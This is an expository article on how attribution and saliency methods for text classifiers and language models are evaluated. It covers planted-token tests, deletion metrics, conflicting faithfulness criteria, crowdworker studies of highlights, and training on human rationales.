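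### How much the settings matter

The same experiments show that versions of the same method can perform very differently. On BERT with single tokens in short snippets, the gradient method has a precision of 0.99 when it uses the norm of the slopes and 0.41 when it uses their mean. Another group had used mean-based versions of the gradient and integrated gradients to look for single planted tokens, and found them only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues think using the mean explains this low rate.

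For integrated gradients, the baseline matters most. With an ordered pair in short snippets, precision on BERT is 0.71 for a baseline of mask tokens, 0.31 for zeros and 0.14 for padding tokens. Explaining the probability instead of the logit can also lower precision. On toxic comments with a single planted token, precision with the mask baseline falls from 0.69 to 0.27. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times the computation but changes the ranking little in most cases.

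LIME benefits from more computation, up to a point. On long reviews with an ordered pair, its precision on BERT rises from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000.

These results also bear on the token "eastwood", which four methods scored very differently in one film review snippet classified by BERT. The gradient norm has the best record on BERT and ranked the name first, which is some evidence that the name mattered to the classifier. That ranking does not show whether the name counted for or against the label.

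### How far the results carry over

The test gives good grounds for saying which tokens the classifier used because the planted tokens always determine the label. But most real cues are weaker and mixed with other evidence, and a method that finds one decisive token might still be bad at ranking a dozen mildly useful words. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination, so they can't say how much the scores would vary after retraining.

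Ribeiro and colleagues had planted weaker cues in their 2016 paper on LIME by adding ten artificial features to product reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training data, but in 10% of both in the test data, which made it useless there. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy was almost identical on held-out reviews where the features still correlated with class, but differed by at least 5 percentage points on the test data.

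A simulated user looked at explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial feature in them, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. The user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with a method that deletes the most influential words one after another. With a gradient-based method, the user did only slightly better than chance. This test is closer to a developer's real problem, although a real user wouldn't know in advance which features were artificial.

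### Texts stitched together from several sources

Poerner and colleagues split newsgroup posts into sentences, shuffled them, and joined ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network assigns a hybrid to the group on Middle East politics, for example, an attribution method scores a hit when the word it ranks highest comes from a post in that group. They discarded the 14% to 20% of hybrids whose assigned topic matched none of the sentences. More than 3,000 remained per network, about twenty times as many texts as in their comparison with human key words.

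On the LSTM, LIMSSE had a hit rate of 0.83, LRP 0.79, gradient-times-input 0.59 and the gradient norm 0.25, compared with 0.22 for random words. These four methods rank in the same order against the human lists, which is mildly reassuring about those lists. The hybrid test also scores a cue like "Kolstad" more fairly, because a method that picks the surname gets a hit if it comes from an electronics post and the network predicts "electronics".

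The hybrid test's reference list is much weaker than a list of planted tokens. A hit shows that the word came from a text with the right label, not that the network used it. A separate linear model trained on the same posts would probably score well too, so the hybrid test has the same main weakness as the check against human key words, even though it needs no annotators.

Another weakness, which Poerner and colleagues mention, is that a positive review can contain negative sentences and almost certainly contains neutral ones. The sentences are at least natural, even if the documents make no sense as a whole.

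### Classifiers simple enough to read

If a classifier is small enough, researchers can see directly which words it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting them to at most ten words for any one review. They took up to ten words from each attribution method and measured recall, the share of the classifier's words that the method found. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both types of classifier on both datasets.

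The method that deletes words one after another did much worse than LIME on the trees. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output. Occlusion has the same problem with "superb" and "brilliant". The deletion method also stops as soon as the prediction changes, so it can return fewer than ten words.

This test suits LIME rather well, because logistic regression is linear apart from the final sigmoid and LIME fits a linear model with a limited number of words. Recall also ignores wrong picks, so if the classifier used only three words in a review, a method could name those three and seven irrelevant ones and still get a perfect score. The reviews are real, but few people need an attribution method for a classifier they can already interpret.

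Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set every weight of four LSTMs by hand, and so knows exactly how they classify strings of symbols, which they do perfectly. In one task, a string counts as true if it contains "a" followed at some point by "b", or any of three other such pairs (b–c, c–d and d–c). Hao built two networks for this task, one that keeps counts of the symbols and one that simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol.

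For the string "aacb", one would expect an attribution to highlight both a's and the b, but not the c. On the counting network, occlusion and gradient-times-input give both a's a score of zero, because either "a" is enough. On the automaton network, the gradient, gradient-times-input and LRP highlight only the last symbol of any string.

Occlusion goes wrong on the automaton network because Hao's version replaces a symbol with zeros, which happen to reset the network to its initial state. Blanking out the "c" therefore erases the network's record of the a's before it and leaves only "b", whose label is false, so the "c" gets a high score even though it is irrelevant. Blanking out the first "a" leaves "acb", whose label is still true, so that "a" scores zero.

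Of the five methods Hao tested, only gradient-times-input and integrated gradients fully matched expectations, and only on the simplest task, deciding whether a string has more a's than b's. Tiny changes in the weights could also alter the scores. Three versions of the counting network gave the same answers and had counter step sizes that differed by less than 0.001, but integrated gradients produced visibly different highlights for them.

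Of the researchers discussed here, Hao has the most certainty about how the classifiers work, but those classifiers are also the least realistic. Training might never produce networks like them. Even complete knowledge of a network doesn't determine what a correct attribution would be. Hao expects both a's in "aacb" to score above zero because each belongs to a matching pair. Someone who wants to know which single deletions would change the answer could reasonably say that each should score zero.

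### Deleting words and measuring the change

Most faithfulness tests in current use need no list and work on ordinary classifiers. The two best known come from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER paper. Let R be the selected words and p(X) the probability of the predicted class for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(X) − p(X without R)

sufficiency = p(X) − p(R alone)

If the prediction depends on the selected words, deleting them lowers its probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means that keeping only the selected words preserves the probability. The name can be confusing, since a lower score means the words are more sufficient. To avoid relying on one value of k, DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

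The linear classifier from the first section gives the review "The acting was dull but the ending moved me deeply" a 0.82 probability of being positive. The contributions to the logit are +1.5 for "ending", +1.2 for "moved", +0.8 for "deeply" and −2.0 for "dull".

| Selected words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ending, moved (top two by exact contribution) | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.94 | −0.12 |
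| moved, deeply (the annotator's choice) | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.88 | −0.06 |

The selection based on the exact contributions does better on both criteria, although the annotator didn't mark "ending". Sufficiency is negative because keeping only the selected words also removes "dull", which counted against the label.

The selections have to be equally long for a fair comparison. A method that selects the whole text gets a good sufficiency score of 0, and deleting the whole text will usually lower the probability a lot.

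### Are the shortened texts a fair test?

Deleting a word removes its evidence, but it also leaves a text unlike anything in the training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. If the probability falls by 0.4, we can't tell from that number alone how much of the fall comes from the missing evidence and how much from the unusual text. Poerner and colleagues object to deletion tests for this reason, and Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the problem by Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal. Hao's automaton network is an extreme case, since the score for "c" comes entirely from how the network reacts to an input that would never occur in normal use.

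The evidence is mixed on how much the method of removing words matters for trained classifiers. In Bastings and colleagues' token-in-context test on short snippets, LIME had a precision of 0.88 on BERT when it replaced removed words with the unknown-word token, but only 0.62 with the mask token. They suspect this is because BERT saw the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, while learning the task. However, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports similar sufficiency scores whether the words outside the rationale are deleted or masked. The similar scores are somewhat reassuring, but both procedures produce strange texts, so they could be wrong in the same way.

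Retraining the classifier on texts with words missing reduces the problem, because shortened texts are then no longer new to it. But retraining produces a different classifier, and an attribution that is faithful to it might not be faithful to the original. A precaution that needs no retraining is to also delete the same number of random words from each text and compare the results. If random deletion lowers the probability by 0.3 on average and deleting the words a method picks lowers it by 0.4, the method's advantage over random deletion is only 0.1.

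### A head start for occlusion

Deletion tests also favor methods that score words by deleting them. For a single word t,

comprehensiveness of t = p(X) − p(X without t) = occlusion score of t

So if occlusion uses the same probability as the test and removes words in the same way, no method can beat it at k = 1. This holds for every classifier and every text, so one learns nothing new from a win for occlusion at k = 1.

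The advantage may still be considerable when k is larger, but it is no longer certain, because occlusion can miss words that duplicate each other. Hao removed the highest-scored symbol from a string, recalculated the scores and repeated this until the string no longer contained any of the four pairs. The table shows the average share of the string removed, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
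|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 62% | 53% |
| Gradient | 98% | 96% |
| Gradient-times-input | 66% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| LRP | 64% | 96% |
| Random order | 96% | 96% |
| Best possible order | 43% | 43% |

On the automaton network, occlusion does far better than the other methods in deletion tests, although its attribution scores don't highlight the expected symbols. Unnatural inputs can't explain this, because any string of these symbols is valid in this task. On the counting network, integrated gradients do better than occlusion, so deletion tests don't automatically favor occlusion.

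Whether occlusion's advantage in this test is unfair depends on what the user wants to know. Occlusion is the right method for finding the word whose removal would change the prediction most, because it measures that change directly. But it is unfair to conclude from this test that occlusion is the most faithful method in general.

### What does a sufficiency score mean on its own?

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* examines sufficiency using human key words instead of an attribution. The researchers trained four language models of similar size on six datasets and compared the probability each model gave the correct label when it saw the full text and when it saw only the key words. They expected low scores to indicate informative key words, and therefore to occur with correct predictions.

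The results were the opposite. The researchers compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency scores to the 10% with the lowest. On the task where training BERT to focus on the key words had helped most, the trained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring texts. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo on another task, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

Some of this probably follows from the formula. The sufficiency score can't exceed the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, so it can reach 0.95 when that probability is 0.95 but only 0.10 when it is 0.10. High scores are therefore more likely for texts that the classifier gets right, whatever the quality of the key words.

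The researchers conclude that the sufficiency score reflects how the rest of the text interacts with the key words, and propose calling it "contextual impact". The average was generally positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, although the human key words were the same. A sufficiency of 0.1 therefore can't be called good or bad in itself. One can still use the score to compare two attribution methods on the same classifier and texts, as long as both select the same number of words.

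### When the criteria disagree

Even such a comparison can depend on the criterion. In 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proved that three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The third, infidelity, measures how well the attribution scores predict changes in the output:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

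Lower infidelity is better. In their proof, each change deletes one feature, so the predicted change in the model's output is that feature's attribution score.

Their example can be restated as a four-word text that a classifier scores at 20. Deleting only word 1 lowers the score by 12, and deleting only word 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. But small groups of words score low on their own. Words 1 and 2 score only 1, words 2 and 3 score 7, words 3 and 4 score 6, and words 1 and 4 score 5.

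| Attribution scores for words 1 to 4 | Top two words | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each criterion. The first explanation has an infidelity of 0 because its scores are exactly the occlusion scores, but its top two words come last on both of the other criteria. Deleting words 1 and 2 lowers the score by 14, because words 3 and 4 still score 6 without them, while deleting words 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, to 1.

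The classifier in this example isn't especially strange, since adding a word never lowers its score. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with real classifiers and texts.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria test different claims, so the choice of criterion should depend on what the explanation is for. In their example of a loan application, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed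 reasons.

If the credit use on file were a mistake, this applicant would have no reason to check it. This is a drawback of ranking reasons by Shapley value if the purpose is to help people find errors. But ranking them by the effect of single corrections gives no weight to two problems when either alone is enough for the full penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that works in both cases.

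### Hiding a sentence in a long prompt

The planting idea also works for language models that generate text. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the password. The place is invented, so the model can't know the answer from anywhere else. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, then attributed the answer to the tokens of the prompt.

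Their hit ratio is the share of the total attribution score that falls on the hidden sentence, the question and the opening instructions. It is different from a hit rate. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a 2024 model that is small by current standards, on prompts of about 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 tokens.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
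| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient-times-input | 13.6% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP (Shapley values) | 15.5% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| AT2 (linear model of attention) | 20.4% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO (the researchers' own method) | 45.3% | 27.8% | 15.4% |

ABO learns how much extra attention to give each token to make the model's answer more likely, with a penalty for boosting too many tokens. It did best with all three models in the study, but the same team designed both the method and the test. Even ABO puts more than half of its total score on text unrelated to the password.

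The hit ratio drops sharply as prompts get longer, which the researchers describe as a collapse in accuracy. But a longer text also has many more irrelevant tokens, whose small scores add up. At 10,000 tokens, AT2's share is nearly eight times what it would be if all tokens had equal scores, compared with about three times at 1,000 tokens. A top-1 hit rate could still be quite high, because it doesn't count the small scores spread over thousands of tokens.

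Also, not every point given to the unrelated text is necessarily an error. Many of these points went to punctuation and to common words like "the" and "of". These contain no information about the password, but the model may still use them in its internal calculations, much as it uses the marker at the beginning of a text. The test establishes where the answer came from, but doesn't identify every token the model used.

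The older methods do better in a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who deleted the tokens with the lowest attribution scores from long documents and checked whether a model could still answer multiple-choice questions about them. With half of the tokens deleted, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 80% of the questions correctly when the gradient norm was used to choose the deletions, 82% with ABO and 46% with random deletions. With 95% deleted, accuracy fell to 10%, 51% and 0%, respectively. The gradient norm is therefore good enough for choosing which half of a document to discard, but not for finding the few words that matter most.

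## What is agreement with human key words useful for?

Developers can use human key words to search for shortcuts, and agreement with those words roughly indicates which highlights readers will understand. Some researchers also train classifiers to rely on the marked words. All of these uses need evidence beyond the hit rate.

### Finding shortcuts

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, note that a mismatch with human key words may be the attribution method's fault, so a developer looking for shortcuts has to rule that out first. The search could go like this:

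1. Plant shortcuts in a classifier of the same design, trained on similar texts, and choose an attribution method that finds them.
2. Apply the method to the real classifier, on texts with human key words, and explain the label that the classifier predicted.
3. Collect the texts in which few or none of the top k tokens are key words. Keep the misclassified texts in a separate pile, since the annotators were explaining a different label there.
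4. Count which unmarked words keep turning up among the top k, and check whether they go mostly with one label in the training data.
5. Delete or replace each suspicious word and run the classifier again. Also insert the word into texts with the opposite label.
6. Decide whether the word is an acceptable reason for the label.

The counting in step 4 matters because most mismatches will probably be harmless. Suppose a classifier relies on a shortcut in 50 of 1,000 texts, and the method finds it in 45 of them. In the other 950 texts, the method's top words miss the key words 20% of the time, perhaps because annotators left out some good evidence. The developer then has 235 texts to check, of which only 45 (19%) involve the shortcut. But if the same surname is the top word in 30 of those 45, counting the top words will reveal the shortcut.

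In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018), for example, a neural network labeled a negative film review as positive. The ten words whose deletion mattered most included "quentin" and "clint" (presumably Tarantino and Eastwood). Nguyen explains that the network had linked such names with praise because of the make-up of its training data. Few annotators would mark a first name as a reason for liking a film. But the ten words also included "unhappy", which an annotator might well have marked as a reason for the correct label, so a developer who collected only texts without a single hit could have overlooked this review.

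A close match doesn't clear a classifier, because it may use a shortcut alongside the marked words.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's results cast doubt on whether people would notice odd highlights without human-marked key words. For each of two datasets, they trained a good network and a clearly worse one, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81 on Amazon product reviews and 0.94 and 0.85 on abstracts of scientific papers. Participants saw each network's top three words or phrases highlighted in the same text and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. The attribution method received 1 point for a confident right answer and −1 for a confident wrong answer.

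On the product reviews, the best of the nine methods averaged 0.07, and highlighting random words averaged 0.02. On the abstracts, the best average was 0.12. The worse networks were trained too little or on too narrow a range of topics, so this wasn't a direct test of finding shortcuts. Still, if people can't tell a good network from a mediocre one by its highlights, it makes sense to have a computer compare the highlights with human marks and pick out the texts worth reading.

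In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to write story passages with injuries that a classifier would miss. The average time per success fell from 20 to 13 minutes when contractors had a tool that highlighted tokens by gradient norm. The tool also suggested replacement words, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the highlighting.

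### Can readers predict what the classifier will do?

Many attributions are shown to readers as highlighted words, and a hit rate doesn't measure what readers can do with them. Nguyen tested this by showing crowdworkers texts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asking them to guess a small neural network's output. The network classified film reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. The instructions included examples of wrong outputs so that workers wouldn't just label the text themselves. The table shows the share of correct guesses with ten highlighted words.

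| Source of the highlights | Film reviews, network right | Film reviews, network wrong | Newsgroup posts, network right | Newsgroup posts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Deleting one word | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gradient (signed) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

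With random highlights, workers correctly guessed the classifier's output for only 57% of the correctly classified film reviews, although they could have done much better by reading the reviews. Many evidently relied on the highlights instead. All the attribution methods helped, but the differences among the better ones are small and change from one dataset to the other.

The texts that the network got wrong are the most informative, because the text itself leads readers to guess the network's prediction incorrectly. For example, the network confidently assigned one email from the atheism group to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". Deleting a few of them changed the prediction, so this attribution would do well in a deletion test. All of the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity group, but lay readers had no way of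 knowing that and guessed atheism. Nguyen suggests also showing the words that count against the label, or how often each word occurs in each class.

Nguyen's film reviews come from the collection that Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko annotated, so human key words were available, but Nguyen didn't compare the methods with them.

### Can readers guess the label from a few words?

In another of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tasks, people saw only a method's top three words or phrases and guessed the text's class. The method scored well if they confidently chose the class the network had predicted, even if that class was wrong. LIME scored 0.69 on the product reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts. LRP scored 0.13 and 0.26 when it selected single words, and 0.26 and 0.44 with phrases.

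This gap is much larger than one would expect from hit rates. On Poerner and colleagues' CNN, LRP had nearly the same top-1 hit rate as LIMSSE, a variant of LIME. Misclassified texts, which made up half of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's sample, don't explain the gap, because LIME still scored 0.74 and single-word LRP 0.26 on correctly classified product reviews. Perhaps a method needs only one good word for a top-1 hit, while readers also have to make sense of the second and third.

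The ranking changed again in a third task, which used predictions the network was unsure about. People saw the predicted probabilities and the top words or phrases for and against the predicted class, then guessed the true class. LIME scored close to zero on both datasets. A method based on decision trees scored best on the product reviews (0.10), and LRP with phrases scored best on the abstracts (0.17). Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME found convincing words on both sides, leaving people undecided. When the network was wrong, every method had a negative score, so the highlights seldom helped people correct it.

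Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, ran a larger study with 800 crowdworkers and seven methods. They first measured how much the methods' top 40 words overlapped on 100 film reviews. The overlap ranged from 28.3%, for LIME and gradient-times-input, to 87.2%, for DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input. LIME shared less than 30% of its words with each of the other methods. The researchers cut the reviews off at 256 tokens. Two random sets of 40 tokens from a text that long would share about 16%, and sets from a shorter review would share more, so some of the lower figures are probably not far above chance.

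The workers saw between 5 and 40 of a method's top words, with dots replacing the rest, and chose a label or "I don't know". In the main experiment, BERT had classified every text correctly, so the true label and the model's output were the same. The readers' score is the percentage of texts whose label most workers recognized, averaged over the different numbers of words, with more weight on the harder settings. Lu and colleagues compare their scores with results from earlier studies, some of which appear in this table.

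| Method | Readers' score, film reviews | Agreement with human key words (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | not reported | 0.17 |
| Gradient | 79.5 | 0.385 | 0.11 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 0.417 | 0.28 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 0.259 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 0.280 | 0.32 |

Agreement with human key words predicts the readers' scores fairly well. In both columns, the gradient and attention score far above LIME and random words, and the order differs only among methods with close scores. Comprehensiveness, a deletion test, predicts the readers' scores poorly, since it ranks LIME first and LIME helped readers least. However, the columns come from different models, and only four methods have a score for agreement with key words.

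It makes sense that the two go together, because annotators mark the words that point to the label, and the workers had to infer the label from the words they saw. But a fixed list of emotional words would probably also do well on both. Only texts that the classifier gets wrong can reveal that such a method doesn't reflect the classifier, and only if readers have to guess the classifier's output. Lu and colleagues repeated their experiment on misclassified texts, but they scored workers on the correct label. With the top five words from integrated gradients, workers recognized the correct label of 50 out of 100 misclassified news articles, compared with 15 for random words. This result is hard to interpret, because an attribution that accurately showed why BERT chose the wrong label should have led workers to that label too.

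LIME's last place in Lu and colleagues' study also conflicts with its first place in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used a CNN and 5,000 altered copies of each text, while Lu and colleagues used BERT and their software's default settings. In Nguyen's study, readers of film reviews did better when LIME used 5,000 copies than when it used 500, so too few copies may partly explain the last place.

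Showing more words didn't always help. With integrated gradients, workers recognized the sentiment of 28 out of 100 film reviews from a shorter selection but not from a longer one. One review was recognizable as negative from 5 or 10 words, but not from 20, 30 or 40. A designer therefore has to test the number of highlighted words as well as the method.

### Single words or whole sentences?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares attributions with language models' own explanations. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the reader and predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of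 exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Top-scored word or short span | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Top-scored sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Highlighting only the word with the highest attribution score was useless for predicting a model's answers. The model's reasoning helped most, but partly because it contained information about the passage that would help anyone answer questions about it. Llama 3's reasoning made predictions of Llama 3's answers 24.0 points more accurate, and it also improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

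Hong and Roth didn't measure agreement with human key words, and they leave open how closely GPT-5-mini's predictions resemble people's. Single words may also be more informative in classification than in question answering, since a word like "awful" can settle the sentiment of a review, but one word rarely answers a question about a passage.

### How people misread highlights

Even when a method selects good words, readers may misjudge the scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading showed random scores, so a word's length and meaning were unrelated to its score.

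The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger colored area. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, and so did words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. The effect of meaning suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would matter to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they didn't see why it would be important.

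Two further studies by the same team, one in German and one with real scores from integrated gradients, confirmed the effect of word length. The study with real scores did not replicate the effect of emotional meaning. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with sentences from Wikipedia and found that the shading of neighboring words also affects how important a word seems. With random scores, a darker "New" in a phrase like "New York" could make "York" seem more important than its own shade implied, while a darker neighbor that didn't form a phrase with the word tended to make it seem less important. With Shapley-based scores, neighbors still affected the ratings, but within phrases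 the influence came from the word to the right.

Annotators in a hit-rate study mark the text before they see any attribution, so these effects don't distort their marks, and a hit rate can't reveal them. If one of two methods with the same hit rate tends to select longer words, for example, the two could leave readers with different impressions, and only a test of the finished display would show the difference.

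### Training on human key words

Human key words can also serve as training material, as they did for Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko. A common approach is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = error on the labels + λ · (difference between attributions and human marks)

The number λ sets how much the match counts. Suppose an annotator marked only "great" in "great food", and we measure the difference as the mean squared error. Attributions of 0.3 for "great" and 0.8 for "food" give a penalty of ((0.3 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²) / 2, or about 0.57. Attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.01. The hope is that the classifier will learn to rely on "great" and then do better on texts where its old shortcuts no longer work.

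Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, tested this on two text classification tasks and six datasets. Training on human key words had little effect on accuracy for texts like those in the training data, but it could bring large gains on other kinds of text, including datasets from other sources and texts that people had edited to change their meaning (from "big dog" to "small dog", for instance). The training helped even when only a few texts had marks, or when the marks came from a general word list. Time spent marking words improved performance on new kinds of text more than the same time spent labeling additional texts. The best way to measure the difference between attributions and marks depended on the task.

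A study of medical texts reached a less favorable conclusion. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of 69 primary sites a cancer had, based on pathology reports. They added the marked passages to the training data as 96,679 short texts, because this had worked better in early trials than using the marks to guide the model's attention. The table shows accuracy on 22,012 test reports.

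| Training data | Basic model | Model with extra attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| The same reports plus 96,679 marked passages | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| The same reports plus 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.908 |

Adding more reports helped both models more than adding marked passages did, and Metzner and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants accuracy to label more reports. When they added only 100 to 1,000 marked passages for each of ten common cancers, the results were erratic. For kidney cancer, the basic model's F1 score was 0.521 without marked passages, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000.

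The basic model did almost as well when it trained on reports *without* the marked passages (0.881) as on full reports, but much worse when it trained on the passages alone (0.801). The passages cover only about 4% of the text, and the rest apparently contains plenty of other evidence. Adding the passages to the training data made the model's attention overlap more with the experts' marks, but adding more reports raised one of the two measures of overlap about as much.

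These results don't necessarily contradict those of Joshi and colleagues. The test reports came from the same cancer registries as the training reports, and Joshi and colleagues found little benefit on familiar kinds of text too. The two teams also used the marks differently.

When training on human marks helps, it may not be because the model learned to use the same evidence as people. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which deals with questions about images, cites an earlier study in which random marks improved accuracy about as much as human ones. Quintin, who reviewed this research on the Alignment Forum, guesses that even random marks make a network respond more smoothly to changes in its input. Researchers therefore need to compare human marks with random ones before crediting the human marks for an improvement. Ying and colleagues made this comparison for their own training method,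 which improved accuracy with human marks but not with random ones.

They also found that individual answers were more likely to be correct when the attribution was both faithful and close to the human marks, but not when it was close to the marks without being faithful. This is a good reason not to treat a higher hit rate after such training as a success in itself. The penalty is lower when the attribution matches the human marks, and a network may be able to reduce it by changing its gradients while its predictions still depend on the same evidence. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues' altered BERT classifiers show that gradients can change without a corresponding change in how a model makes its predictions.

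Researchers have proposed other scores for whether a model is "right for the right reasons". Ying and colleagues tested three that rely on human marks: the model's accuracy when given only the parts people marked as important, its confidence when given only the unimportant parts (lower is better), and how often its answer stays the same when the unimportant parts change. Scores that captured good reasoning should help predict which models will do well on unfamiliar data, but these three didn't improve on a prediction from ordinary test accuracy alone. The experiment covered image questions, so text classifiers could behave differently. For now, a developer who wants to know how a classifier will handle a new kind of text should test it on labeled examples of that kind.
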